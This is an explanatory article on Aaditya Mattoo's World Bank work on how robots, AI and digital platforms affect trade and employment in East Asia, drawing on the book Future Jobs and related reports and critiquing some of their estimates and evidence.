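People feared that robots would remove poor countries' main advantage, cheap labour. If a machine in Germany can sew a shirt for less than a worker in Bangladesh, the shirt company has little reason to stay there. But robots also make firms more productive. A German carmaker that automates its assembly line can cut prices, sell more cars and buy more wiring and seats from abroad.

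The report was cautiously optimistic, concluding that the new technologies were more likely to increase trade overall than to reduce it. It cited evidence that industries in rich countries that adopted more robots had also imported more from developing countries. Trade in hearing aids had also grown after their makers switched to 3D printing, even though the technology in theory allows a company to produce anything close to the customer. Andrenelli and López-González use the same product to show how digital technology can increase trade in goods.

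This evidence covers trade more than workers. A country may export more wiring while its seamstresses lose their jobs, and total imports from developing countries can rise while some of those countries export less. The report also appeared before the chatbots and AI agents that can now do much office work.

### Can services lead development?

The usual path out of poverty in East Asia was to move farm workers into factories and export what they made. In December 2024 Mattoo argued for a model based on services in "Services Are the New Road to Development", an article he wrote with Indermit Gill, then the World Bank Group's chief economist. His regional office published a longer study, *Services Unbound*, that month.

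The summary in the World Bank's *East Asia and Pacific Chief Economist Office* attributes the change to both technology and policy reform. Economists have often thought of services as slow to improve and hard to export, because a barber can cut only one head of hair at a time and the customer has to be there. These limits don't apply to an online accountant, who can serve clients in other cities or countries if the law allows it. Reform matters because a foreign accountant who can't get a licence gains little from the technology. Better services can also help manufacturers, as Mattoo's Czech and Indian studies found. In their 1999 paper, Schuknecht and Perez-Esteve estimated that activities suited to electronic trade, mainly distribution, finance and business services, made up around 30 percent of GDP.

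But workers in the region's developing economies have moved mainly from low-productivity farming to low-productivity services, according to *Jobs and Technology*, the October 2024 update from Mattoo's office at the World Bank. Many of these jobs are informal, such as selling food on the street, and most people who leave farming do not move into online work such as accounting. The office's April 2026 update still describes new jobs as being in low-productivity services.

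*Jobs and Technology* ranks wages highest in skilled services, followed by manufacturing, low-skilled services and farming, so even a move from a farm to a market stall may raise a worker's income. The larger gains are in skilled services, but less than a third of the region's workers have a college education. The regional office recommends training workers and opening services to trade and investment. Both are sensible, but training takes years, and a country that needs jobs for millions of people with little schooling may still need factories.

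### From *Jobs and Technology* to *Future Jobs*

*Jobs and Technology* combined Mattoo's work on trade with his work on technology. Ergys Islamaj led the team, and Mattoo was one of its six core members. They argued that East Asia had grown by exporting to open markets and using a lot of labour, and that both were now under threat. Trade tensions endangered exports, while robots, AI and digital platforms were changing the link between growth and jobs. The report's special focus examined three ways technology changes this link: by creating new tasks, making workers more productive, and replacing some of them.

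AI also complicates the case for services that Mattoo and Gill made two months later. A job done remotely for a client on another continent usually consists of reading, writing and calculating on a screen, which is the kind of work AI does best. Panagariya's list from 1999 included call centres, indexing and technical transcription, all now obvious candidates for automation. *Jobs and Technology* warned that AI threatened mainly services workers. The technologies that let a poor country sell office work abroad may therefore also reduce how many people it can employ to do it.

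The office then revised and expanded the special focus into a book, *Future Jobs*, which the World Bank published in June 2025. Omar Arias, Daisuke Fukuzawa, Duong Trung Le and Mattoo, all from the core team of the earlier report, wrote it. The book draws on background papers about automation in manufacturing, AI exposure and digital platforms, and on further analysis of technology in farming.

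## What has Mattoo argued about robots, AI and jobs in East Asia?

Mattoo covers the subject most fully in *Future Jobs*, a World Bank book he wrote with three colleagues. They conclude that industrial robots have so far increased employment in East Asia, although many low-skilled workers have lost out, and that it is too early to know how AI will affect jobs. The chapters are unsigned, so readers can't tell which arguments are his.

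In the World Bank's launch press release (2025), Mattoo repeated the warning from *Jobs and Technology* that new technologies and changes in trade were challenging East Asia's model of growth. He wanted countries to train workers to use the technologies and to open "the region's long-protected services sectors" to trade and investment. The second recommendation follows from his earlier work on services.

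He returned to the subject in October 2025, when he was due to present that month's regional update and moderate a panel on jobs. In its announcement of the event, the World Bank (2025) said that the region's exports faced higher trade barriers and that the region's workers had to cope with robots, AI and digital platforms.

### When does a machine replace a worker?

The book applies two tests: whether a technology can do the tasks that make up a job (technical feasibility), and whether using it costs less than paying workers (economic viability). Robots can do routine manual tasks such as welding and assembly, while AI can do routine office tasks and, increasingly, less routine ones such as translation.

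Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot costs $60,000 to buy and install, lasts ten years, needs $2,000 of maintenance a year and does the work of two people. Ignoring interest, it costs $8,000 a year. A factory that pays each worker $3,000 a year would save only $6,000 in wages, so it keeps its workers. A factory that pays $7,000 would save $14,000, so it buys the robot. If the robot's price falls to $30,000, it costs $5,000 a year, and the first factory buys one too.

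This explains much of the pattern of robot adoption in the region. Cambodia and Myanmar have many routine factory jobs, but wages are so low that robots rarely save money. Malaysia and Thailand, which are richer, began adopting robots in large numbers in the early 2000s, and China and Viet Nam followed in the 2010s. The Philippines still has few robots, and rubber and plastics firms had 72.5 percent of them in 2022. These firms can use simple, cheap models, while carmakers need expensive ones.

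The World Bank team's estimates of robot costs are less convincing. They put the cost of a carmaker's robot at $41,883 for each worker it replaces and compare this with a year's labour costs. The figure is based on a unit cost of $21,407, a working life of nine years and an assumption that one robot replaces 4.6 workers. Since 21,407 × 9 ÷ 4.6 = 41,883, the team multiplied by the robot's lifetime. If $21,407 is the purchase price, they should have divided by nine to spread it over the robot's life, which gives about $517 a year per worker replaced, before installation, programming and upkeep. If $21,407 is already an annual cost, then $41,883 is a lifetime total, which can't be compared with one year's wages.

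Either way, robots look too expensive in poor countries. The ranking of robots by price and the evidence on where firms have installed them are still right, but the estimated income levels at which robots become profitable are unreliable.

### What did robots do to jobs in Viet Nam?

The book's most detailed evidence on robots comes from Viet Nam between 2014 and 2020. No data show which Vietnamese firms have robots, so the World Bank team estimated how exposed each district was:

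*exposure to robots = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the district's jobs in 2011 × robots adopted by that industry in Viet Nam)*

A district that made electronics in 2011 scores high when electronics firms buy robots, while a rice-growing district scores close to zero. The team then compared changes in employment and pay across districts. A Vietnamese industry may buy robots because it is already growing, so the team predicted its robot adoption from the same industry's average adoption in 54 countries.

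Rapid adoption was associated with gains of around 10 percent in employment and 5 percent in labour income. The gains went to people with at least a secondary education, while those with less saw no significant effect. Men and women benefited about equally. Workers over 50 gained fewer jobs than younger ones, and their hourly wages did not rise significantly.

Salaried employment fell among low- and middle-skilled workers in routine physical jobs, such as machine operators, a loss that the average doesn't show. Informal employment, which the study defines as work without an employment pension, rose among the low-skilled in the same districts. The team infers that many displaced workers moved into informal jobs. That is plausible, but the study compares districts and doesn't follow individual workers.

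The 10 percent may also include the effects of trade. During these years Viet Nam joined new trade agreements, courted foreign electronics firms and attracted production that was leaving China because of US tariffs. Foreign firms dominate the industrial zones where most of the robots are. A district that already made electronics was therefore likely to get new factories anyway. The 54-country average would also predict robots there, because electronics firms were buying them worldwide. The team allowed for each district's initial characteristics and for changes that affected a whole part of the country, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

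### How many jobs did robots create and destroy?

The book's best-known estimate is that between 2018 and 2022 robots displaced 1.4 million low-skilled formal workers (3.3 percent of low-skilled formal employment) and helped create 2 million formal jobs for skilled workers (4.3 percent of skilled formal employment). The estimate covers five Southeast Asian countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam. The World Bank summary of the book mentions the five-country scope, but the launch press release does not, so a reader could easily think the estimate covers the whole region.

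The biggest omission is China, which has more robots per factory worker than any of the five countries. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), whose study the book cites, found that robots had a large negative effect on employment and wages there. The World Bank team replies in part that industry's share of employment in China rose as robots spread. But that share might have risen faster without them. Other studies in the book found that robots displaced few workers in Thailand and that productivity gains outweighed displacement in Indonesia. The claim that robots have increased employment is better supported for Southeast Asia than for the region as a whole.

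The numbers are also imprecise. For Viet Nam alone, the team estimates that robots displaced 66,800 low-skilled formal workers (90 percent confidence interval: 14,900 to 118,800) and created 254,700 formal jobs for people with tertiary education (38,500 to 471,000). The intervals overlap, so the two numbers may be about equal. The five-country totals have no confidence intervals, and a separate calculation that sorts workers by education instead of skill gives 1.67 million new jobs rather than 2 million.

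### Which jobs are exposed to AI?

AI was too new for the team to repeat the robot study, so they used two existing scores to examine which jobs it might affect. The first, from Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), measures AI exposure by how closely the abilities an occupation needs match what AI can do. The second, from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023) at the International Monetary Fund, measures AI complementarity, or how likely AI is to help the worker instead of replacing them. This score is based on the skills a job needs and its social, ethical and physical setting. A teacher and an office clerk are both exposed, but a school still needs an adult in the classroom, so AI is more likely to help the teacher.

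The World Bank team used the median of each score to classify occupations as high or low. About 10 percent of jobs in East Asia and Pacific are both highly exposed and highly complementary, compared with about 30 percent in advanced economies, mainly because more people in the region farm, build and assemble things, and fewer are managers or professionals. This leaves fewer workers at risk from AI but also fewer in a position to benefit. Women and educated workers are the most exposed to AI, whereas robots mainly threatened people with little education.

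Even the 10 percent may be too high, because that estimate relies on the assumption that people in the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere. A bookkeeper who works on paper has less use for AI than one who works in accounting software. In a background paper for the book, Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2024) used surveys of what workers actually do, which roughly doubled the estimated gap in exposure between the least developed countries they studied and the United States.

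The scores also rank occupations against each other, so they don't measure how many jobs AI can do at a given date. The exposure score is from 2021, before ChatGPT, and much of the data on workers is from about 2022.

### Was it too early to judge AI?

The book says, reasonably, that AI had not spread far enough in the region for anyone to estimate its effect on jobs. The team found no significant link between exposure and employment growth, but this result also calls for caution because the employment figures cover 2010 to 2019, before generative AI was in common use.

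They also found that more exposed occupations paid less in most of the five Southeast Asian countries. The AI chapter interprets this as a sign that AI was already hurting those workers. The overview more cautiously suggests that routine jobs with little social contact may simply pay less. That explanation is more plausible given the age of the data.

Later evidence suggests that adoption is still limited. The regional office's April 2026 update found that 13 to 17 percent of multinational subsidiaries in China and Thailand use AI. Multinationals tend to adopt new technology early, so the share among local firms is probably lower.

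A separate World Bank report from August 2026, probably the *World Development Report 2026*, supports the view that AI threatens fewer jobs in poorer countries. Roy writes in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* that the share of jobs generative AI could automate is over three times as high in rich countries as in poorer ones. Kitson (2026), in *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows*, puts the share in rich countries at about 14.2 percent, which implies less than 5 percent in poorer ones. These figures count jobs that AI might take over, so they are not comparable with the 10 and 30 percent in *Future Jobs*, which count jobs where AI might help.

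The regional office covered AI and jobs again in its October 2026 update. Mattoo had left the office by then, and he did not direct the *World Development Report 2026*, so neither report is good evidence of his views.

### Will AI affect jobs in the same way as robots?

The World Bank team attributes the gains from robots to East Asian factories selling to the whole world. When robots lowered their costs, the factories won enough extra orders to need more workers overall. This depends on the automation happening in East Asia. An American insurer, for example, could use AI to process claims itself and cancel its contract with a firm in Manila that does the work now.

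The Philippines is the clearest test, because many people there work in call centres and other office jobs for foreign clients. The book reports that about 26 percent of Philippine jobs are highly exposed to AI and have low complementarity with it. About two-thirds of the firms in the outsourcing industry's association had adopted or tried AI, mostly to help staff. If AI makes these firms cheaper and better, they may win more clients, as the factories did, but clients that can use the same AI directly may not need them.

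Low wages also protect workers less from AI than from robots. A factory has to buy and install a robot, while a company can rent AI for a single task. Clients on an online marketplace can compare the price of AI directly with a freelancer's.

AI has become much better at this kind of work since the book came out. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent managed 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The agent still fell short on most projects, and the index doesn't measure how many freelancers lose work.

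This weakens the book's suggestion that online marketplaces such as Upwork and Freelancer can help skilled workers in developing countries reach clients abroad. The book itself cites Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), who found that freelancers in highly exposed occupations lost work and earnings after generative AI arrived. Mattoo's case for opening services markets is less affected, because cheaper and better services would still help other businesses. It is less clear how many jobs the services firms themselves would create.

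### Training, mobility and taxes

The team's first recommendation is training in digital, social and advanced technical skills. Some of this training is cheap. For 25 cents per student, Indonesia taught pupils in 2,404 schools that ability grows with effort, and their scores in the national mathematics exam improved. Advanced skills are more expensive to teach, and they help only if there are jobs that use them. Several countries in the region already have more graduates than they have demand for, according to the book, so the team also wants reforms that create skilled jobs.

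The second recommendation is to make it easier for people to move to new jobs. Household registration systems in China and Viet Nam keep many people on farms by limiting migrants' access to public services. The book cites Bryan and Morten (2019), who estimated that reducing barriers to internal migration in Indonesia could raise productivity by around 20 percent. The team also recommends retraining displaced workers, citing successful programmes in Denmark and Austria. Those countries have good records of who has lost a job, but a government may struggle to find displaced workers who have moved into informal work.

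The third concerns taxes that favour machines. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a worker and a machine each cost $10,000 a year and do equally good work. A payroll tax raises the cost of the worker to $12,000, and a tax allowance cuts the cost of the machine to $9,000. The firm then replaces the worker, even though output does not rise. The team wants governments to remove such advantages, which is a milder step than taxing robots.

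Countries that tax capital lightly compared with labour tend to have more robots. The team admits this is weak evidence, because they measured capital taxation by corporate income tax, which is a poor guide to how governments tax robots. The evidence that taxes encourage too much automation comes mainly from the United States and other rich countries.

### Platform work and its critics

Digital platforms are the third technology in the book, and their effects on jobs are mixed. When ride-hailing apps arrived in Viet Nam, motorbike drivers, most of whom already worked informally, earned 20 percent more. Car drivers' earnings also rose, but the gain soon faded, possibly because the platforms had offered temporary bonuses to attract them. The World Bank team found signs that salaried workers were leaving formal jobs for informal platform work.

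Labour advocates have criticised the World Bank's optimism, though not Mattoo personally. Truthdig's *AI Has a Labor Problem* (2026) argues that gig workers' experience gives reason to doubt the Bank's confidence in AI unless there is strong regulation. Common Dreams' *How the World Bank Can Ensure AI Jobs Are Really 'Better'* (2026), a version of the same article, argues that governments have to enforce workers' rights to a living wage, protection when they are too ill or injured to work, and the power to negotiate conditions.

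The book's proposals for social insurance address part of this. In Malaysia, the ride-hailing company Grab adds 5 percent to what its drivers pay into a government retirement scheme. The Danish cleaning platform Hilfr gives cleaners employee status, with pensions and paid leave, once they have worked through it long enough. The team cites a survey experiment in which Malaysian gig workers were willing to give up a little income for unemployment insurance or a pension.

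Most of these schemes are voluntary, and the proposals don't include minimum pay or collective bargaining. The World Bank team also wants governments to reform labour rules that raise the cost of employing people, because they can lead firms to automate more. The advocates want stronger rules for a group that currently has few. A minimum fare in Hanoi, for example, would help drivers who kept their customers, but others might lose some rides. The book's evidence on earnings doesn't show which effect would be larger.
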